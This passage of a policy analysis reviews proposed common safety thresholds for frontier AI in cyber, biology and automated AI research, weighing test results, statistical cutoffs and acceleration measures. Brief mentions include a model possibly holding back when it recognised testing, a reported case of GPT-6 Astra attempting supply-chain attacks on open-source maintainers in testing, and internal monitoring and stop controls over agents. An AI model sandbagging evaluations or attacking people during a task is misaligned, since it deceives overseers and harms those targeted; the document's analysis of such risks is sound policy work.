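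Restricting access also works only until someone publishes the weights of a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open models of mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly 6 to 10 months. If the gap stays about the same, limiting a dangerous model to vetted customers gives defenders roughly half a year to prepare.

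A single model can be released under more than one set of conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's most capable broadly deployed model and its first to reach the Critical cyber level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cyber functions, with a programme for defensive work to follow. An analyst would have to calculate the expected harm from the public version and from the restricted functions separately. Expected harm also leaves out the drawbacks of the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could mistakenly stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

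The near-zero figure for internal use is the most likely to mislead, because the formula covers only people who misuse or steal a model and leaves out harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take. OpenAI tightened its internal controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For Astra, it added encryption of saved versions of the model, tests that the model must pass before internal use, and monitoring that alerts staff who can stop its work. Some of these measures guard against the actions that the formula leaves out.

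### The proposed floor

Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues base their common floor on the test alone. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones even once. The number of attempts, the software through which the model acts and the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt would all be fixed in advance. The token limit matters because evaluators have not yet found a point where extra tokens stop helping.

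The authors' main argument is that no model had completed the attack before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change in what models can do. A yes-or-no rule also avoids arguments about whether the threshold should be 5% or 10%. They say the floor would stand even if their harm estimates changed. It can't depend on those estimates, because they assign nearly $50 billion in harm to a model with no completions.

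The floor is probably somewhat lower than OpenAI's High threshold. One way to reach High is to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and The Last Ones is not one. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The attack also starts from inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that it was uncertain whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Erring on the low side is reasonable for a minimum that every developer should accept.

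Anterola and colleagues also want higher levels, for models that find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities and for models that break into hardened networks. For the first, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws, on the grounds that the best models solve only about 20% of it. That figure was out of date, since a month earlier Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had found that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum.

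### One lucky run

The paper applies the floor only if the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the model's completion rate is above zero, so that the floor doesn't depend on "a single noisy draw". A Clopper–Pearson interval is a range of true rates compatible with an observed number of successes. At the usual 95% level, its lower end is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time.

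For 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower bound p solves 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.0025. This is above zero, so the floor applies. The same is true of one success in any number of attempts, because a model with no chance of success cannot succeed even once. The rule is therefore equivalent to "at least one completion" and does not protect against a lucky run.

| Completions in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate | Above zero? | Lower bound above 5%? |
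|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No | No |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | No |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes |

In a joint evaluation with AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, whereas the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The proposed rule would still put Kimi K3 on the same side of the floor as those US models.

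Whether that is a mistake depends on what the floor is for. A model that succeeds one time in ten is still useful to an attacker who can make ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to publish the weights. But the rule would treat a model with a true success rate of 1% the same way if it succeeded at least once, which would happen in about 10% of ten-attempt tests and 63% of 100-attempt tests. Developers who tested more thoroughly would be more likely to trigger the floor, so everyone has to use the same number of attempts.

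A positive cutoff would fix this. If the lower bound had to exceed 5%, a model would need 3 completions in 10, and Kimi K3 would fall below the floor. However, the test would miss more cases. A model with a true rate of 20% would fail to reach 3 completions in about two out of three tests. With 50 attempts, the same cutoff requires 7 completions, and that model would reach it about 90% of the time. AISI put the cost of one full attempt at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models, so 50 attempts would cost around $4,250, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

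A more cautious regulator could put the burden of proof on the developer and apply the floor unless the *upper* bound is below 5%. Zero completions in 10 attempts would not be enough, because that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 31%. The developer would need 72 attempts without a completion. For a test this cheap, either version is better than the published rule. The choice between them depends on whether a missed dangerous model or an unnecessary restriction would do more damage. The cautious version seems right for weights that nobody can recall.

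### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues illustrate the need for a common floor with two models that came out about two weeks apart. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, rated it High, added safeguards and opened a trusted-access programme for some users. It had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, a result also reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7. The paper reports that it completed the same test in 6 of 10 attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

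In April, AISI reported 3 completions for Mythos Preview. The figure of 6 comes from AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which reports results for a newer version of the model and gives GPT-5.5 3 completions instead of 2. Epoch AI explains that the stronger version of Mythos Preview is the one Anthropic had given to outside organisations on April 7. Even a gap of 6 to 2 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because there were so few attempts. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Epoch AI's combination of about fifteen cyber tests is better evidence. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about 2 to 3 months ahead.

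Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, but it still restricted Mythos Preview. It gave the model to participants in Project Glasswing, an initiative to secure important software, and offered them up to $100 million in credits for using it. This release was more restricted than GPT-5.5's. If Mythos Preview counts as limited to vetted customers and GPT-5.5 as public with safety filters, then under the paper's assumptions the expected added harm from Mythos Preview is about $0.3 billion a year, roughly a hundredth of the $33 billion for GPT-5.5.

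Anterola and colleagues say the responses differed because only one company had a threshold. A common floor would have required stronger safeguards for both models, but both got some anyway. The floor would have mattered more to people outside the companies. Nobody could have predicted from Anthropic's policy that the company would restrict the model, and no published commitment would have stopped it from deciding differently about the next one.

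### Newer models and harder tests

CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had completed The Last Ones by the summer of 2026. The best two completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

AISI had meanwhile built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For 12 out of 12, the Clopper–Pearson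 lower bound on the success rate is about 74%, so luck can't explain the result. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

Zero Energy is still easier than a well-run company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' later.

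Several other cyber tests have little room left, as the table shows.

| Test | What it measures | Strong result in 2026 | Room left at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking-competition tasks | Mythos Preview essentially saturated it | Almost none |
| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | Mythos Preview essentially saturated it | Almost none |
| AISI's short tasks | Single hacking skills | Mythos Preview solved the six longest every time | Very little |
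| The Last Ones | Attack on a weakly defended network | 7 of 10 in July | Some in the rate, none for "any completion" |
| ExploitBench | Turning browser flaws into working attacks | Leading US models averaged 76% in July | Some |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a hardened network | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | None for the Astra models |
| FrontierCyber | Attacks on targets such as browsers, phones and cloud databases | GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 | A lot |

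The ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. FrontierCyber belongs to the security lab Irregular. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 34 of FrontierCyber's challenges and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI nevertheless rated Astra Critical, a level whose definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The two assessments don't necessarily conflict, because they used different targets and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. But a government that relied only on Irregular's tests might not have reached OpenAI's conclusion.

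The Last Ones can still serve as a minimum. It separates models such as Kimi K3 from weaker ones, and smaller developers will keep reaching it for the first time. It no longer helps decide when a leading developer should move to stronger safeguards, because a model that solves Zero Energy every time would presumably complete The Last Ones, the easier attack, almost every time. OpenAI rated Sol as High and GPT-6 Astra as Critical, but models below both could already complete The Last Ones.

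Zero Energy does separate those two, which makes it a plausible test for a higher floor. The evidence so far comes from three models from one company, tested on a network with a known fault. The test may also not stay useful for long. Models first completed The Last Ones in April and were solving its much harder successor every time by December, so a floor tied to a named test would need a way to replace the test at least once a year. The classified benchmark behind the US covered-model designation has the same problem, and outsiders cannot know whether it still separates the leading models.

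## Translating thresholds for biology and automated AI research

Expected harm works as a common unit for cyberattacks because past attacks have left records of attempts and losses. Biological weapons have no such record, so when Anterola and colleagues apply their method to them, it produces a list of missing evidence instead of a floor. For automated AI research, they abandon expected harm and propose a floor based on how fast AI is improving.

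### Similar wording, different findings in biology

Biology looks like the easiest of the three concerns to harmonise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that the frameworks of six member companies contained slight variations on one threshold. A model crosses that threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon, compared with what they could do using other resources.

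But nobody has defined "significantly". Some frameworks say "meaningful" or "material" instead, and each developer judges for itself how much help qualifies. Amazon's wording, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, also requires that a non-expert could "reliably" make and use the weapon. A model that raised a novice's chances of success from almost nothing to one in ten might count as significant help under Anthropic's threshold but not meet Amazon's.

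In 2025, developers with similarly worded thresholds reached different conclusions about their models. Anthropic provisionally declared its lower threshold crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May, Anterola and colleagues report. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while admitting that it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind decided in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. We can't tell from the wording whether Gemini 3 Pro was less useful to a novice or Google DeepMind wanted stronger evidence before declaring a crossing. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, so developers sometimes called a threshold crossed only because they could not rule it out.

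The upper level is even less settled. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that its threshold for novel weapons, read very literally, described "many models already". It said this reading missed the risks it cared about and that it would probably revise the text. Version 3.4 of its policy now refers to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is a higher bar than giving significant help. An official who had tied a response to the old wording would have had to choose between following the text and following Anthropic's account of what it meant.

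### No test covers the whole path to harm

To support a common floor, a test should leave room for better models to score higher, have some validation from outside the company that uses it, and cover the whole path from planning an attack to carrying it out. The Last Ones, a cyberattack test, roughly met these criteria when Anterola and colleagues chose it. They looked for an equivalent test in biology and found none.

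| Test | Room for higher scores? | Validated beyond one developer? | Part of the path it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes; leading models score about 52%, experts about 22% | Yes | Practical laboratory knowledge |
| Long-form biothreat questions | No | Yes | Planning |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | Little | Yes | Planning and laboratory protocols |
| TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Partly; only OpenAI uses it | Practical laboratory knowledge |
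| Biological sequence modelling | Yes | Partly; only Anthropic uses it | Design |
| Expert uplift trials | Not applicable | Partly; only Anthropic runs them | Nearly the whole path |

The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two requirements, but models already score more than twice as high as experts on it. A high score also doesn't show that a model can help someone overcome every practical obstacle to making a weapon. The uplift trials come closest to measuring that help, but outsiders can't repeat them and other companies don't run the same ones.

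A better test would still leave some gaps. There have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in the modern era, so estimates of attempts or success rates can't be checked against past cases. Anterola and colleagues therefore analyze only the chance that an attempt succeeds, and assign no values to attempts or casualties.

They treat an attempt as a series of stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. As an invented example, suppose a novice has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly, 10% of obtaining what it needs, 2% of completing the laboratory work and 10% of using the result. The chance of completing everything is

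0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If a model makes planning certain to succeed, the overall chance of success rises to 2 in 10,000. If it raises the chance of success at the laboratory stage from 2% to 20%, the overall chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Planning has much less room for improvement than the practical stages.

The same reasoning explains why a model can score full marks on planning questions without making an attack likely. Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on this reasoning too heavily. First, some stages have several possible routes, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Second, laboratory automation and AI design tools are turning some physical obstacles into information problems, which models are good at. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, whom they cite, dispute that the practical knowledge was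 ever as hard to convey as most people assume. None of this work demonstrates a complete path to a weapon, but it is a reason to keep measuring the practical obstacles.

The paper specifies a future floor. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, giving each estimate as a range, and a computer would draw from those ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of possible results. The floor would apply if the 90th percentile of the spread exceeded a set level, such as a doubling of the chance of success. This rule is cautious because the floor would apply even if only about 1,000 of 10,000 simulations showed a doubling.

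The paper also proposes that the uplift come mainly from the practical stages, on the grounds that gains in planning leave the overall chance unchanged. Its own formula doesn't support this. In the example above, perfect planning doubles the overall chance, and a method based on expected harm should count that doubling whichever stage it comes from. Excluding planning gains would make the floor looser than the method implies. The floor is also meant for attacks with mass casualties, whereas California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model that made a smaller attack much easier could fall within the law's definition and stay below the floor.

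### What the uplift trials show

In Anthropic's expert trials in May 2025, protocols that people wrote with Claude Opus 4's help scored 1.82 times as high as protocols written without it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 in November was 1.97, just short of the 2 that the company had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors, so the earlier increase was not a reliable guide to whether the next model would pass 2.

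Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and the figures had no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the reversal could be noise. For example, if the margin of error on the second result were 0.3, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.67, below the earlier result, to 2.27, well past the signal. Opus 4.6 might also have recognised that it was being tested and held back.

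Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret, because the trials compare scores rather than chances of success. A protocol can earn most of the marks despite containing one mistake that would make it fail. If nearly every protocol has such a mistake, scores could double while the chance of success stayed close to zero. Anthropic recognised something like this problem in its April 2026 assessment of Mythos Preview, in which no plan was both much improved by the model's help and likely to work.

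*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) came closer to measuring success itself, through a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is good evidence that in mid-2025 models' high scores on written tests did not translate into a large advantage for novices in practical work. A 2024 RAND study of earlier, weaker models had also found that AI help made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

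However, "no significant difference" does not rule out a real effect. Suppose half of 153 people have a model's help and 10% of the others succeed. If the model doubled the success rate to 20%, a trial of that size would detect the difference less than half the time. The models in the trial were also more than a year old by December 2026.

Anthropic's latest judgements are firmer for the upper threshold than for the lower one. It treated Opus 5.5 as having crossed the lower threshold in September 2026, and judged in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the upper one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), thezvi agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. A government mapping these thresholds should record both judgements as Anthropic's declarations, because there is no shared scale for comparing its models with another company's.

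### Five times faster for three months

Automated AI research is easier to translate, because developers already describe it in terms of speed. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. OpenAI's framework describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained "for several months". Google DeepMind gives no number.

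Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all three could accept, which is met when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They argue that this amounts to the same extra progress as Anthropic's threshold.

| Rule | Time | Speed | Progress, in months at the normal pace | Extra months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 12 months | 2 times normal | 24 | 12 |
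| Proposed floor | 3 months | 5 times normal | 15 | 12 |

The paper's Appendix A gives the general version. Let r be the normal amount of progress in a year and m the number of months for which the fivefold pace lasts. The extra progress is

- Anthropic: (2r − r) × 1 year = r
- OpenAI: (5r − r) × m/12 = r × m/3

The two amounts of extra progress are equal when m = 3. If capability grows exponentially, the extra progress is a multiple instead of a sum, e^r for Anthropic and e^(r × m/3) for OpenAI, and these are also equal when m = 3. The algebra is right, but the thresholds match only if "several months" means three. If OpenAI meant six, its threshold would imply 24 extra months, twice as many as Anthropic's. The derivation also assumes that 2024 was a typical year, which it may not have been.

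The two rules require the same amount of extra progress, but they aren't interchangeable. A company that moved at three times the normal pace for a year would gain 24 extra months, double what Anthropic's threshold requires, but would not meet the floor, which requires five times the normal pace. Anterola and colleagues accept this because they want the minimum that every developer has already agreed to, and the rule that takes effect last is the easiest to agree on. Because the floor takes effect last, it is a poor first warning for a government.

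### Measuring progress, fitting a trend, detecting a break

The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks of varying difficulty into one scale. New benchmarks can be added when old ones become too easy. The main alternative was METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. By the spring of 2026, it was running out of hard tasks. Lee (2026) observed in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is too wide to distinguish a fivefold acceleration from no acceleration.

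The trend is the slope of a line fitted to past scores over a fixed baseline period. If the analyst kept updating the baseline, steady acceleration would raise the trend along with the scores, and the ratio between them might never reach five. The line measures a company's normal rate of improvement if it is fitted to that company's models, or the field's rate if it is fitted to the best models from any company.

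To detect a break, the analyst takes a company's newest leading model and an earlier one that came out at least three months before, and calculates

rate = (new score − old score) ÷ time between them

If this rate is at least five times the trend, the company has crossed the floor. The paper applies this test to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index, which aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days after Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic's rate was about 2.7 times the trend. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the floor.

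Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days earlier, gives a ratio of 3.3. The difference shows how much the ratio depends on which two models the analyst picks. The baseline is also a line between just two models, but neither ratio is close to five.

### The floor on late-2026 evidence

In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on its index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the floor would require 70 points a year, or 17.5 points in three months. The 5-point jump, equal to about four months of normal progress, beat the trend but was far below the floor.

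A longer comparison is less affected by single jumps. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154 in November 2025, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The 20-point rise from 154 to 174 in just under a year is about 1.5 times the trend rate. The ratio could be from 1.1 to 1.6 if we account only for the interval on the older score.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. Its central finding, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic's scores on its version of the index had grown 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The whole interval is below five, but it includes two, the pace in Anthropic's own threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought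 the company had already crossed that threshold.

Pretraining loss gives a very different answer. On November 22, OpenAI published data on how well its base models predict the company's own code. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown.

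| Measure | Compared with | Speed-up | At least 5 times? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7 | No |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025, including unreleased models | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | No |
| Epoch AI's index, best models, November 2025 to November 2026 | Trend since September 2024 | About 1.5 | No |
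| OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 | 2022 through 2025 | About 7 | Yes |

None of these results crosses the floor, because the floor uses the capabilities index. If it used loss, OpenAI would have crossed it, since the faster pace had lasted much longer than three months.

### Why the measures disagree

An acceleration ratio depends as much on the old pace as on the new one, and OpenAI's loss barely changed for years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. During that period OpenAI was making progress through reinforcement learning and reasoning, which loss doesn't measure. When the company improved its pretraining again, the pace looked much faster because the baseline was nearly flat. For example, if loss had been falling by 0.02 a year and then fell by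 0.14 in a year, that would be a sevenfold acceleration, even if the models' overall abilities had been improving quickly all along.

Some of the curve's shape might also be a measurement artefact, a concern that thezvi attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord but doubts. For instance, OpenAI's models have not all divided text into tokens in the same way. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Near that limit, loss would fall by smaller amounts, but each fall would bring a larger gain in ability, so the measure could understate progress.

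The choice of baseline causes a similar problem for the capabilities index. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024. If the present trend is 14 points a year, the older one was perhaps 7. The gain of about 20 points over the last year is then 1.5 times the recent trend but nearly three times the older one. Anthropic used to specify the pace of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline, while OpenAI uses 2024, so the companies could disagree about whether the same progress amounted to a doubling of the pace.

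Benchmarks also reward different skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have probably not aimed much of their recent training at such conditions. METR warns of the same effect in its Anthropic study, since the index contains tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate improvement on other tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show real work improving much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predict.

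Staff surveys suggest otherwise. Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February case on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of an earlier survey.

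Even if the employees were right, the company would not be moving 12 times faster. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

If half of the work goes 12 times faster, the whole project goes about 1.8 times faster. Waiting for experiments to run, or for people to make decisions, soon takes up most of the time.

Sources also disagree about what causes an acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. OpenAI attributes its improvement in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The proposed floor refers to progress that a model causes, but its test measures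 only speed. Anterola and colleagues suggest that speed alone might justify stronger safeguards, because biological and cyber risks would arrive sooner whatever the cause. I think they are right, and dropping the causal wording would make the floor much easier to apply.

### Why a break in the trend shows up late

A benchmark trend shows that research has sped up only after that research is finished, when the new model is already available to speed up the next round. Anterola and colleagues consider this a reason for developers to accept the floor, since a company that crosses it will probably be moving even faster by then.

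Suppose a developer releases a model on January 1, works at its normal pace until April 1, and then works five times faster. Its next model, released on July 1, reflects three months at the normal pace and three at the fivefold pace, which add up to 18 months of normal progress in six months. The measured ratio is 3, so the floor doesn't apply, even though the developer has already kept up the fivefold pace for three months. A model released on October 1 reflects 15 months of normal progress in three months, so the ratio is 5 and the floor applies. By then the developer has made two and a half years of normal progress since April.

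The delay gets longer if the developer holds back a finished model. In the example, postponing the October model until January would spread the same 15 months of progress over six months and lower the ratio to 2.5. Anterola and colleagues prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, and accept that this may require audits.

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 by adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic had completed training runs for three such models between July and October. An outside analyst with only public scores would have seen the smaller number, and would have seen it later.

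Earlier evidence is also harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative from the public version of its assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry about publication, but a much weaker reason to keep the evidence from a government agency that can protect it.

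### The measures Anthropic proposes

In the December 2026 paper on pacing the frontier, Kaplan compares a capabilities index with loss, the measure OpenAI proposed. Unlike loss, the index includes gains from reinforcement learning, which is why o3 scored 12 points above GPT-4.5 despite having a worse loss. That gap is about nine months of progress at the baseline pace that Anterola and colleagues used.

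A capabilities index still detects acceleration only after it has happened. In September, Anthropic had proposed the R&D Automation Index, which measures the research process itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes how the index rates each area of AI development from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people oversee it. By August, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any area.

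The speed-up formula gives a rough conversion from these percentages to research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, research would go about 1.35 times faster. Doubling the pace would require AI to take over 50% of the work, and the fivefold floor would require 80%. These figures are simplifications, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and more than 90% of Anthropic's research already involved AI at least as a collaborator. But a government watching the AI-led share rise from 1% to 26% in six months would have had reason to ask questions well before the capabilities index showed a break.

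OpenAI's *Research acceleration* instead reports its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The average could therefore rise quickly while poor performance on one type of task still delayed the whole process.

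Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, and that its monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions. Safety work received around 6% of the company's compute for AI research in one week of July. Anthropic would like other developers to publish comparable oversight figures regularly, but it acknowledges that no standard methods exist and that using AI to grade AI-generated work has its own risks. Until developers agree on what counts as "leading" a task, a figure of 26% could mean very different amounts of automation at Anthropic and OpenAI.

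## How separately defined triggers produce mismatched responses

Thresholds and triggers can differ harmlessly, as when a developer has to notify an agency at a lower score than the one that stops a release. Harmful differences show up when developers and governments apply their rules to the same real model or incident. The combined response can go wrong in five ways, and each tends to come from different parts of the rules.

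| Effect | How it shows | Part usually at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | A dangerous finding or event requires no response from either side | The concern, which leaves the event out, or a level that is too high |
| One side acts too late | Its response follows the release, theft or attack that it should have prevented | The deadline, or an indicator that lags behind events |
| Conflicting instructions | One side permits what the other forbids | Who decides |
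| False alarm | One side restricts a model that poses no unusual danger | The indicator or the level |
| Same rule, different results | Two testers apply identical wording and disagree about whether a model has crossed the line | Who measures, and how |

To find which part is at fault in a particular case, an analyst can list when the relevant facts first existed, when each side learned of them and when each side acted. The analyst then considers whether correcting each part alone would have changed the response. If an agency would have acted in time under a shorter deadline, the deadline is at fault. If no deadline would have helped because the law doesn't cover the event, the concern is at fault.

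False alarms are the hardest to recognise because a justified restriction can end the same way. When a government restricts a model and lifts the restriction two weeks later, the danger may never have existed, or the developer may have removed it. To tell which, an analyst has to find out what changed between the two decisions.

### When two testers apply the same rule

Agreeing on a rule doesn't guarantee that two organisations will reach the same answer. Suppose a model truly completes a task 10% of the time, and the rule takes effect if a tester sees even one success. A developer and an agency each run ten independent trials. For either of them,

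- chance of no success = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35
- chance of at least one success ≈ 0.65

They disagree if one sees a success and the other sees none. Either of them could be the one that sees it, so

chance of disagreement = 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.45

Both see a success about 42% of the time, and neither does about 12% of the time. In the remaining cases, nearly half of the total, they reach opposite conclusions about the same model even though they apply identical rules honestly.

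Running more trials helps with this model but creates the same problem for a weaker one.

| True success rate | Chance of disagreement, 10 trials each | Chance of disagreement, 50 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 5% | 48% | 14% |
| 10% | 45% | 1% |
| 20% | 19% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

With a stricter cutoff, testers would still disagree, but about models with higher success rates. If the rule required three successes in ten, two testers assessing a model with a true success rate of 30% would reach different results about 47% of the time. Any pass-or-fail rule has a range of true success rates near its cutoff where two testers will often disagree, and extra trials can only narrow that range.

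When the developer and the agency run different numbers of trials and disagree, the one that ran more is usually the one that saw a success. If the agency runs 50 trials and the developer runs ten, they disagree 35% of the time about a model that succeeds in 10% of trials, and in almost all of those cases only the agency sees a success. A politician who hears only that the agency found something and the developer didn't might suspect a cover-up, when the developer just ran fewer trials.

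Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If its true rate is 10%, another agency repeating the test would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no completions. The two agencies could resolve the disagreement by pooling their trials and applying the rule once. With 20 pooled trials, a model with a 10% rate would trigger the rule 88% of the time, instead of 65% with ten. But pooling would also raise the chance that a model with a true rate of 1% triggers the rule by luck, from about 10% to 18%. Pooling is impossible with the classified US benchmark unless agencies give developers the results, which Order 14409 leaves to the agencies' discretion.

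People can also disagree about what a rule requires. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the relevant language in the framework was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). More trials would not resolve that dispute. SB 53 makes a developer's own wording enforceable, so ambiguity that was once an internal matter can now become a legal issue.

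### Two US interventions before the framework existed

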